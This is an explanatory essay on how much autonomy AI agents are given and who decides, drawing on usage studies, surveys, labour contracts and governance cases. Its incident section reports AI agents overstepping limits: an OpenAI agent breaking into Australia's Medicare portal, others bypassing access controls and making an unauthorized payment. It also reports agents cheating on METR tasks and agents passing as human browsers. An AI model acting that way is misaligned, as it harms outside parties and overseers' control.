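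The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives another reason to think that some of this progress came from developers' spending on reinforcement learning. It estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterward. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing spending, because laboratories can increase a small budget quickly but not a large one. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't fully separate capability from autonomy, because laboratories also use reinforcement learning to make models better at mathematics and other work that needs no action in the world.

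### Tests that reward working alone

Developers try to improve the scores that customers and rivals will compare. Feng and colleagues suggest that laboratories focus on automating tasks partly because standard tests measure whether an agent can finish without help. Their examples include OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in ordinary computer programs, and TheAgentCompany, a set of 175 tasks that a software company employee might do.

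Two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A completes 60 correctly and gets 40 wrong without noticing. Agent B completes 55 correctly, gets 5 wrong, and asks a question about each of the other 40, of which it completes 35 once it has answers. Agent A scores higher on a test that allows no help, by 60 to 55, but Agent B completes more tasks in an office where someone can answer its questions, by 90 to 60. A laboratory that chose by test score would release the agent that does worse in that office.

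The same kind of score can understate how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used an AI's ability to complete certain tasks unaided, such as AI research, as a warning sign in their safety policies. An agent that can earn money only after someone clicks "approve" would fail a test of earning money alone, but it could be nearly as risky as one that needs no approval.

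Developers can also train for a particular test. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about the original chart, counted only six tasks lasting two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. The tasks had public descriptions, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by having it practice similar contests. The post doesn't show that any developer did this. Agents sometimes cheat on their own, too. In METR's May report, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

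Some evaluators are starting to test models on messier work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organization's regular jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards they apply to people. The best models met about 65% of the requirements. This is a more realistic measure of capability, but it still doesn't reward an agent for knowing when to consult a colleague. Feng and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to doing so, by measuring how much human help an agent needs.

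### One model, three products

Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture wholesaler has to check 200 supplier invoices a month against the original orders before paying them. A software company could offer her the same AI model in three forms, and in all three the model judges 196 of the 200 invoices correctly.

| | Chat | Assistant that asks | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Whatever she pastes in | Inbox and accounts, plus draft payments | Inbox, accounts and bank |
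| What it does | Points out that an invoice bills for 120 chairs when the order was for 100 | Matches each invoice to its order and prepares the payment | Pays invoices that match and emails suppliers about the others |
| What she does | Pastes in each invoice, pays it or complains | Approves or rejects each payment | Reads a weekly log |
| Her time per month | 10 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
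| Wrong decisions that take effect | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The last row assumes that she catches three of the model's four errors when she looks at every invoice. The company can turn the chat product into the assistant, and the assistant into the unattended agent, without making the model better at reading invoices. The first change requires connecting the product to her inbox and accounts, and the second requires connecting the bank and removing a button.

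Switching from chat to the assistant saves her more than eight hours, and switching to the unattended agent saves another 80 minutes. Most of the time saved therefore comes from giving the software access to her records rather than from removing her approval. At 20,000 invoices a month, however, the approvals alone would take about 167 hours, roughly a full-time job, so the wholesaler would have a much stronger reason to drop them.

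The unattended agent does need one skill that the others can manage without, which is recognizing a suspicious invoice and stopping before it pays. A criminal might send an invoice that matches a real order but gives new bank details. A careful bookkeeper would phone the supplier before paying, but if nobody is going to look, the agent has to notice the danger itself. The company would have to train and test for this, and a model that was very good at comparing numbers might still miss it.

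### Where capability stops and decisions begin

A laboratory that wanted only the best possible adviser would still have trained a model on text and taught it to follow instructions. It would probably also have let the model search the web and run code, since Gwern is right that these actions improve answers. A model with those abilities can already plan a job and write the commands for it, and an outsider needs only an afternoon to add the loop that runs them. To this extent, autonomy comes with capability, and a laboratory that refuses to sell agents can't be sure that its customers won't build them.

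A model that only gives advice doesn't need a stored password, permission to spend money, or practice buying things in simulated shops. Someone chose to provide each of these, and could have withheld them without making the model less intelligent. Training is harder to reverse than permissions. A company can restore an approval button in its next update, but it can't easily remove habits that a model learned over months of training, such as guessing when it could have asked.

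Some of these steps are also much harder for outsiders to copy than others. AutoGPT's users could switch off its approvals in 2023, but they couldn't make GPT-4 reliable over a long job. Laboratories made models more reliable on long jobs by paying to train them on long tasks. That decision probably did more to make unattended agents practical than anyone's decision to remove approvals.

Anthropic's study of how customers use its agents found that people gave the agents less autonomy than the models could handle, which suggests that capability doesn't automatically produce autonomy.

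## Do buyers and users want more autonomy?

Rising use of agents does not by itself show that people want them, because the figures combine people in very different positions. A freelance programmer who turns off approval prompts is choosing the setting she prefers from those available. An engineer whose employer tracks AI use may use an agent only to keep his job. The manager who pays for that agent may never use it herself. She buys it because she expects the company to benefit, and she may overestimate how much.

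### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed evidence about people who run agents themselves comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions from two sources: Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. In the API data, it saw only single actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and couldn't link them into sessions. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools for taking such actions.

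Anthropic timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Time is a crude measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner and so appears less autonomous. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because its user base doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, hobby projects may also have lengthened the turns in December.

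### Why a smooth rise matters

The figure rose steadily, without the jumps at each new release that we would expect if better models alone had lengthened these runs. Anthropic concludes that other causes contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious jobs and product improvements. If that is right, the models could already have worked alone for longer than people asked or allowed them to. Anthropic calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

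Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two durations aren't directly comparable. A model that did five hours of human work in 42 minutes would already be using all the ability METR measured.

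The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. A study by He and colleagues of the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output found that developers took up each new model over months. Such gradual switching would make a sudden jump in capability appear as a gradual rise. Of the three major releases they list, only Opus 4.5 came out between October and January.

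The word "overhang" also suggests that people should use the spare autonomy. The Decoder noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI were making a similar argument, and all three companies earn more when customers delegate more. A customer who stops a run after ten minutes may have a good reason that no test measures, such as being responsible for the result.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

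People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. In a session of four turns, if interruptions were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 19%

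for a newcomer and

1 − 0.91^4 ≈ 31%

for an experienced user. Anthropic thinks that people stop approving each action and start watching for trouble. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people stopped it.

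But the experienced users are an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the product would have left. If 20 of 100 newcomers always skip approvals, and all 20 stay while 50 of the others quit, the share who skip approvals rises from 20% to 40% even though nobody has changed their habits. Only a study that follows the same people over time can separate this effect from growing trust.

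A person appeared to be involved in 87% of API actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which have more steps to approve. These percentages are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where people can test a change and undo it. Lawyers and doctors may be slower to let agents act on their own.

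Anthropic used the study to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action, which it has a commercial interest in avoiding. The study's data support the narrower point that people have other ways of supervising an agent, but they don't show that people interrupt in time to prevent harm.

### Keeping the plan, handing over the steps

Anthropic's follow-up study in June, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

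People who knew their subject well delegated more. An expert's instruction led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's, even when they were doing the same kind of work. Anthropic could verify success, for example from passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people of intermediate skill or better. The study left out sessions with no person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use and presumably leave more of the decisions to Claude.

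Programmers seem to want a say in what an agent sets out to do, but many find approving each step a nuisance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

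On August 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude Code's default of asking for approval with "auto mode" for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Anthropic announced in October that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Programmers who skip approvals now may never have chosen to, as they had to in February, so the older figures are better evidence of what users want.

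### Ten million Muses

Consumers have had less time to get used to agents. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. Meta told investors that by October 21, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Zuckerberg said that a quarter of them used it every day, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. The payments company Stripe had to raise credit limits in the first week.

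Ten million is about 3% of the two countries' population. Basic use of Muse is free, so consumers risk little by trying it, and three quarters of those who set one up don't use it daily. A minority who book flights could account for the average purchase of $200, even if most users buy nothing. Zuckerberg also had a reason to present shopping favorably, because Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Still, people have spent money through Muse, which is stronger evidence of demand than what they say they might do.

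The Pro subscribers who got Dots first were paying $100 a month. OpenAI called them "the power user audience" and "eager early adopters" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other users want. Altman told Ortiz that the limited release would help OpenAI learn how people used the product.

### What people tell pollsters

In surveys, most people say they want to keep the final decision, especially when money is involved. Practical Ecommerce reports that Ipsos asked 1,500 American adults in February 2026 whether they would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval. Of those born between 1997 and 2012, 27% said yes, compared with only 4% of those born between 1946 and 1980, excluding the oldest baby boomers. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* describes a survey in which three quarters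 of respondents were uncomfortable with an agent that pays on its own, even if they could set spending limits first.

The research firm Gartner (2026) concluded from a January survey of 322 American consumers that people want AI to help them find and compare products but don't want it to make the purchase. Only 31% were willing to let it even narrow their choices when buying household supplies, and 28% when buying electronics.

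People are more comfortable letting AI act for them when little can go wrong. EY's *AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans* (2026) reports that 16% of the more than 18,000 people surveyed worldwide had used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the previous six months. The detailed results (EY, 2026) show that 36% would prefer AI to apply discounts automatically at checkout, where a mistake would cost the shopper very little, and 34% would like it to contact customer service and fix problems by itself.

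Survey answers about autonomy depend heavily on how pollsters ask. People readily say they want control when they have to give up nothing for it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a better question that asked people to weigh control against speed in high-stakes settings such as handling money. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting, even if this made it slower.

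Most of these surveys also came before Muse and Dots, so many respondents were imagining a product they had never used. Chain Store Age reports that in two surveys by Radial, a logistics company, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had done it. Radial also found that 53% would require approval before any purchase. Experience with these assistants may make consumers less cautious or convince them that their caution was sensible.

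Muse's early success is consistent with the surveys. Even if three quarters of people are uncomfortable with an agent that pays by itself, the remaining quarter is many times larger than the 3% who have set up a Muse. Muse users may also have approved many of their purchases before they were made. People can use AI regularly without being happy about it in general. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI.

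### Orders and leaderboards

Employees often have less choice than consumers about whether to use AI. He et al. mention that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools. High use at such companies is poor evidence that the staff want agents.

In spring 2026, some technology executives treated heavy AI use as an achievement in itself. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that Meta ran an internal competition rewarding employees for using tokens. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer who cost $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of them. Employees competing to use tokens benefit from giving an agent a long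 job, even if nobody needs the result.

Companies began limiting AI use when the bills grew. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping their employees' use and Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. A consultant at Bain & Company told ABC News that token costs at the big businesses her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. A company that paid her example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers would spend $48 million a year. Some of that spring's growth in use came from incentives such as the leaderboard, so not all of it reflects demand for agents.

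At the company He and colleagues studied, output per developer barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, then kept rising with further use. The announcement did prompt many developers to start, but 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never adopted either of the tools the researchers could track, although some may have used others.

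The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, which allows for changes that affected everyone, AI multiplied output by 1.46 and so accounted for about 14 of the 44 pull requests. Spending on Claude Code had reached $856 per developer per month, or roughly $61 for each additional pull request, not counting the time people spent reviewing it. That is cheap if the change is useful. The spending comes to about $10,000 a year per developer, or a twenty-fourth of what Huang recommended.

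The benefits were uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. Adoption raised output by 44% in code projects the company had started since 2022. The estimated gain in older projects was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. A manager who saw only the company average might order everyone to use agents, including people whose work hardly benefits.

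### More code, slightly more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Software that completes lines of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Most of the gain therefore came from tools that keep a person closely involved. Companies earn money from these changes only if they lead to something customers value.

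The increase shrank at each later stage. The same developers worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared overall across four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate that AI's output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model treats output as

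(½x^−3 + ½h^−3)^(−1/3)

where x is the amount of code and h is the human effort at the next stage. The power of −3 follows from the elasticity, but the equal weights are only for illustration. If x and h are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to about 1.21, and even unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26.

Gwern would see this as a reason to automate the later stages too. But the same result could justify spending more on tools that help people review and design software, since their effort is scarce. The study can't show which would work better. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and new apps may need more than three months to attract users.

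We can't tell how useful agents are from users' opinions alone. He et al. cite research in which developers liked early code-completion tools even though the tools had little or no measurable effect.

### What managers think they are buying

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) examined companies' reasons for using AI agents, drawing on 138 conference talks their engineers gave between September 2024 and September 2025. The researchers used AI models to analyze the talks, and two of the researchers reviewed the results. Speakers hoped to reduce manual work and offer customers a more personal service. They also cited the falling cost of running models and pressure from senior leaders. It isn't clear how much each reason mattered, and the talks probably underrepresent abandoned projects, which companies seldom present at conferences.

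The talks also suggest that managers can want automation without wanting much autonomy. Teams usually started with simple tasks and gradually gave their agents more freedom. When they automated a process from beginning to end, they often fixed the order of the steps in advance. An insurer that wants to process claims without staff may want software that follows the same procedure every time rather than an agent that chooses its own steps.

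There is less evidence that agents save companies money. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but the keenest teams probably switched to it first. Vincent Gusdorf, who runs AI analysis at the credit-rating company Moody's, told ABC News that it was very easy to use AI to create something you don't need. Nadella warned that customers were handing over their data as well as paying for tokens, although he was promoting Microsoft's alternative at the time. The Bain consultant said that many of her firm's big clients were looking more closely at the returns on their AI spending.

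### What a choice reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. This works best when the person choosing also pays, lives with the results and has good alternatives. The freelancer who turns off approvals meets these conditions fairly well. An employee under orders doesn't, and a Muse user pays little because Meta hopes to charge merchants instead.

Even customers who choose freely can choose only from what companies have decided to sell. Few have compared a leading agent with an AI adviser that received as much investment. The households in Cowan's history that bought electric refrigerators were in a similar position.

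Default settings make choices even harder to interpret. In February, new Claude Code users had approvals switched off in about 20% of sessions, although approvals were on by default. Suppose that, now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default, 20% of users switch approvals back on. About 60% would probably have accepted either default, so Anthropic would have made the decision for them, but the new figure alone would suggest that 80% want an agent that doesn't ask. The comparison would be imperfect, because auto mode includes a safety check and so differs from simply skipping approvals. Anthropic could provide better evidence by randomly assigning each new user one of the two defaults and publishing how many changed it.

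## Who else is affected, and what say do they have?

AI agents affect people who, unlike the buyer, can't cancel them or change their settings. These include a nurse whose hospital installs an agent, a shopkeeper whose website agents visit, and a patient whose health data sits on a server that an agent breaks into. How much say these people have depends on whether they belong to a union, what the law requires, and whether anyone tells them what happened.

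### What 1,500 workers wanted

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers about particular tasks, whereas most surveys cover their opinions of AI in general. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford University team surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. Each worker first described their job in a short recorded interview. They rated only tasks they knew, after considering how much they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. The main question was how much they would want an AI system to do the task if it could do so completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

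Workers' average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. In 69% of the responses of 3 or more, workers said automation would free up time for more valuable work. Strong agreement either way was rare, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or higher and 6% averaging 2 or lower. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

Workers also rated how involved they wanted to stay in their tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership with the AI. Fifty-two AI experts judged how much human involvement each task needed, and for 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary. A developer who followed only the experts would leave workers less involved in many tasks than they want to be.

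To see where start-ups were putting their effort, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks in the survey. Of these matches, 41% were to tasks that workers had little desire to see automated, which the team calls a critical mismatch.

That figure is weaker evidence against the companies than it may seem. If the team used the same cutoff as for the 46.1% figure, workers were unenthusiastic about roughly 54% of the tasks, so companies that picked tasks at random would have matched unwanted ones more often than these did. The tasks workers wanted to hand over also didn't have significantly more or fewer companies, on average, than the rest. Most of the matches were in software and business analysis. Start-ups seem to be ignoring workers' wishes rather than working against them. Acemoglu's theory predicts roughly this,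 because a company has little reason to consider people who aren't its customers.

The task averages are also fairly rough, because the survey collected only about 7,000 ratings, or at most about eight per task. If five people answered 4 and three answered 2, the average would be 3.25. The task would then count as one that workers want automated, even though three of the eight would rather keep most of it. Some workers may also have hidden their real views for fear that an employer would see them. Even a careful survey gives workers no power over the decision to automate.

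### Contracts that mention AI

A union contract gives workers some power because they can enforce it. Several American unions have recently won clauses on AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes an agreement between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions that brings workers' input into decisions about AI. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* covers a Washington bookshop where a contract for seven workers allows AI to enhance their work but not replace them.

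The Kaiser agreement gives workers a say in how the employer uses AI. Most of the other clauses only limit the consequences. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, collected by the teachers' union AFT (2026), rules out layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI tools. The university could still reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave. If a department of 100 people lost 8% of its staff each year to retirement and other jobs and replaced none of them, it would have about 66 people after five years without any layoffs.

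These clauses refer to AI or generative AI, not to agents in particular. That is probably wise, since there is no agreed definition of an agent and an employer could argue that its software didn't qualify. The newspaper publisher McClatchy, by contrast, uses the word "agent" for software that may be closer to a tool. Its "Content Scaling Agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude, rewrites articles for different lengths and audiences. Staff at its Tacoma paper learned about it after a reporter came across a clumsy rewrite of a colleague's feature without his byline, according to a Northwest Labor Press story that Phillips quotes at length in *WHAT WE'RE READING*. The reporters' union, the NewsGuild, made AI a centerpiece of its contract campaign, but by then the company had already chosen the software and started using it.

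Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, interviewed Crystal Braunwarth of the British Columbia Federation of Labour, who said employers were "flat out refusing" to negotiate over AI because it was new and changing too fast. She pointed out that her own union's contract, which covers about 10,000 film and theater workers, has had protections for years. In Ontario, two large public-sector unions have also brought AI into their contract talks, but Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) suggests that a recent arbitration ruling reflects employer resistance.

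Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need more bargaining power to match their employers'. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* adds that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and recommends bargaining across a whole industry. This would help with a problem that AI laboratories also face in an arms race. A hospital that promises to keep its staff may lose business to one that doesn't, but neither gains an advantage if the same contract binds both.

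Some countries give workers a say without a union. In Germany, employees can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's consent, or a ruling from a conciliation panel, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees. An agent that logs its exchanges with staff could easily fall under that rule. The council can bargain over how the employer uses the agent but has no influence over the laboratory that designed it.

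### Ninety-two days

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Workers at least have an employer to bargain with, but Australians had no relationship with the agent.

OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Almost 100 pages of government emails and texts show who learned of this and when. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

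| Date in 2026 | Days after the breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | 0 | The agent took public and non-public data from the portal |
| August 12, at the latest | 54 | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia collects security tips from the public |
| September 11 | 84 | Staff found the email during a daily check |
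| September 15 | 88 | Staff confirmed that the portal had a security flaw |
| September 19 | 92 | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days and the Australian government for nine. OpenAI was unaware for up to 54 of its 83 days, which is a failure of monitoring. It then took another 29 days to send an email, which is harder to excuse. Competition may explain why a laboratory trains agents in a hurry, but it doesn't explain that delay.

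OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or other personal information. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the late notice. Three other government systems may also have been affected. If the agent had copied patients' records, those patients would have gone three months without knowing to watch for fraud.

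By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of what researchers call misalignment, in which a model disobeys instructions or does something its developer didn't authorize and wouldn't have wanted. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. Some affected only the company's own systems, but others put outsiders at risk from an experiment they knew nothing about. One agent got around the access controls on a government website to download 24 years of hospital bed data, and another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had never given it.

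How quickly the public learned of an incident seems to have depended on how OpenAI classified it. When its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI treated this as a security breach and announced it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. When a swarm of agents took over pages on a German wiki, OpenAI treated it as another example of a known research problem, and a moderator had to delete what the agents had written. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees said that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. The company said in a statement, printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases.

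OpenAI has since set some deadlines. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that it will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and OpenAI gave no limit for them. So the people outside OpenAI with the most reason to want news may wait longest for a public account. Some delay is justified because publishing a security flaw before the owner has fixed it helps criminals, but this does not justify a delay in telling the owner privately. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's systems, also avoids a strict timetable for publication.

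### How Chrome settled an argument about advertising

Third parties and users can also lose their say less visibly, when engineers write the technical rules that determine what agents can do. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied four earlier kinds of software that acted on people's behalf: ad blockers, the recommendation systems of sites such as YouTube, automated investment advisers and spam filters.

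Ad blockers show the process most clearly. They began in the mid-2000s as small browser add-ons that stopped ads from loading. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a shared list of what to block. Anyone could read it, argue for a change, or copy it to start a rival version. By the late 2010s, one popular blocker had about 100 million users by one estimate, and websites that relied on advertising were losing money.

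In 2011 the company behind that blocker began letting "acceptable" advertisements through and charging large advertisers for this. In 2017 an industry group with Google among its founders published its own standards for bad advertisements. Neither the people who maintained the lists nor consumer organizations had a formal seat in the industry group. Google later enforced these standards for all Chrome users.

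Google also announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system. Under the old design, a blocker could inspect each request a web page made and decide whether to cancel it. Under the new one, the blocker has to give Chrome a limited number of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. The volunteers' lists no longer work fully in Chrome, the most widely used browser, even though Google didn't ban any blocker or forbid any rule. They still work fully in Firefox, which kept the old design.

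Google said the change would improve security and speed, and it had a point. Malicious software could abuse the old powers, and researchers had found that about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules went unused in typical browsing. Gamba and colleagues object that Google, the largest seller of the advertising in question, turned a disagreement about what people may block into an engineering matter, which they call depoliticization. People who dislike the result can switch to Firefox, but this changes nothing for those who stay with Chrome, and neither group has a body to appeal to.

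In the 1990s and early 2000s, volunteers published lists of computers that sent spam, and people argued openly about who belonged on them. Large email providers later replaced these lists with software trained on their own customers' mail. Much less spam reached inboxes, but senders lost most of their ability to challenge a decision. In 2003, a florist whose order confirmations landed in customers' spam folders could have looked up whether her mail server was on a list and asked the volunteers to remove it, but today she may never learn why her messages were filtered.

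A service can therefore get better for nearly everyone while the few people it harms lose any means of correcting it. Gamba and colleagues don't establish that one change caused the other or settle whether good filtering required a closed system. Many people would gladly accept this trade-off, but the florist had no say in it.

The other two cases help explain when people keep a say. People never had one over recommendation systems, because each platform owned the software, the data and the goal from the start. Investment advisers in the United States were already subject to laws about serving their clients' interests, and their regulator has to invite public comment and can be taken to court. But a formal say doesn't guarantee success, and in 2025 the regulator dropped a proposal to extend its conflict-of-interest rules to advisers' algorithms after the industry opposed it.

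We can't estimate how often this happens from four cases chosen for their contrasts. The study is also mostly about users, whose interests can conflict with everyone else's. The publishers who lost advertising revenue were third parties to the ad blocker, and giving its users more control made the publishers worse off.

### A protocol with eight companies on its board

Gamba and colleagues see the same pattern beginning with the Model Context Protocol, a set of technical rules for how agents connect to outside services such as a calendar, a shop or a database. The protocol defines what counts as a tool and what data can pass between the tool and the agent. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others adopted it within months. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

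Anyone can read the protocol, use it for free or propose a change, and its maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But the foundation's governing board consists of Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a company's influence depends on how much it pays. Users' organizations have no formal standing. Someone harmed by a rule in the protocol has no procedure for challenging it, and the board has no duty to consider the public interest.

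The study may overstate the board's power. It lists the board's responsibilities as investments, the budget and membership criteria, so the board's control over the protocol's text looks indirect. Anyone who dislikes the protocol can also run a modified version. But most people use an agent hosted by a company, and that company decides which services the agent can reach.

Other technical bodies have made stronger promises. The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's basic standards, says decisions should favor end users where interests conflict, and the World Wide Web Consortium ranks users' interests above those of the people who build websites or browsers. The foundation could easily adopt a similar rule. Gamba and colleagues also want formal seats for users, a way to challenge rules that harm them, and records of agents' actions that outsiders can inspect. The last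 proposal needs care, because a complete record of what a person's agent read and bought would reveal a lot about that person.

A rule that favors users may not help the owners of websites their agents visit. An owner may want to know that a visitor is software and who runs it, while the user may prefer the agent to pass as a person so that websites don't block it.

### Visitors without name tags

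At the moment the user would usually get his way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. It found no documented policy for 21 of them of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. Only seven had published the stable technical details that a website needs to recognize them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home internet connection, and the maker of one agent advertised that it could browse "like a human".

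Website owners traditionally ask automated programs to stay away by posting a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages to avoid. Its designers had search engines in mind, and compliance is voluntary. Agents working for a particular user often ignore it. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that its assistants work just like a human assistant and so needn't obey the file. Amazon threatened to sue Perplexity because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent. A small shop is unlikely to make such a threat, and may not know that agents have visited its site.

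The researchers looked for 45 items of information about each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 (17%). The gaps were much larger on safety, where they found nothing for 135 of 240 items (56%). They found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25, though nine agents had published capability scores. Companies differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Code had information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information on one.

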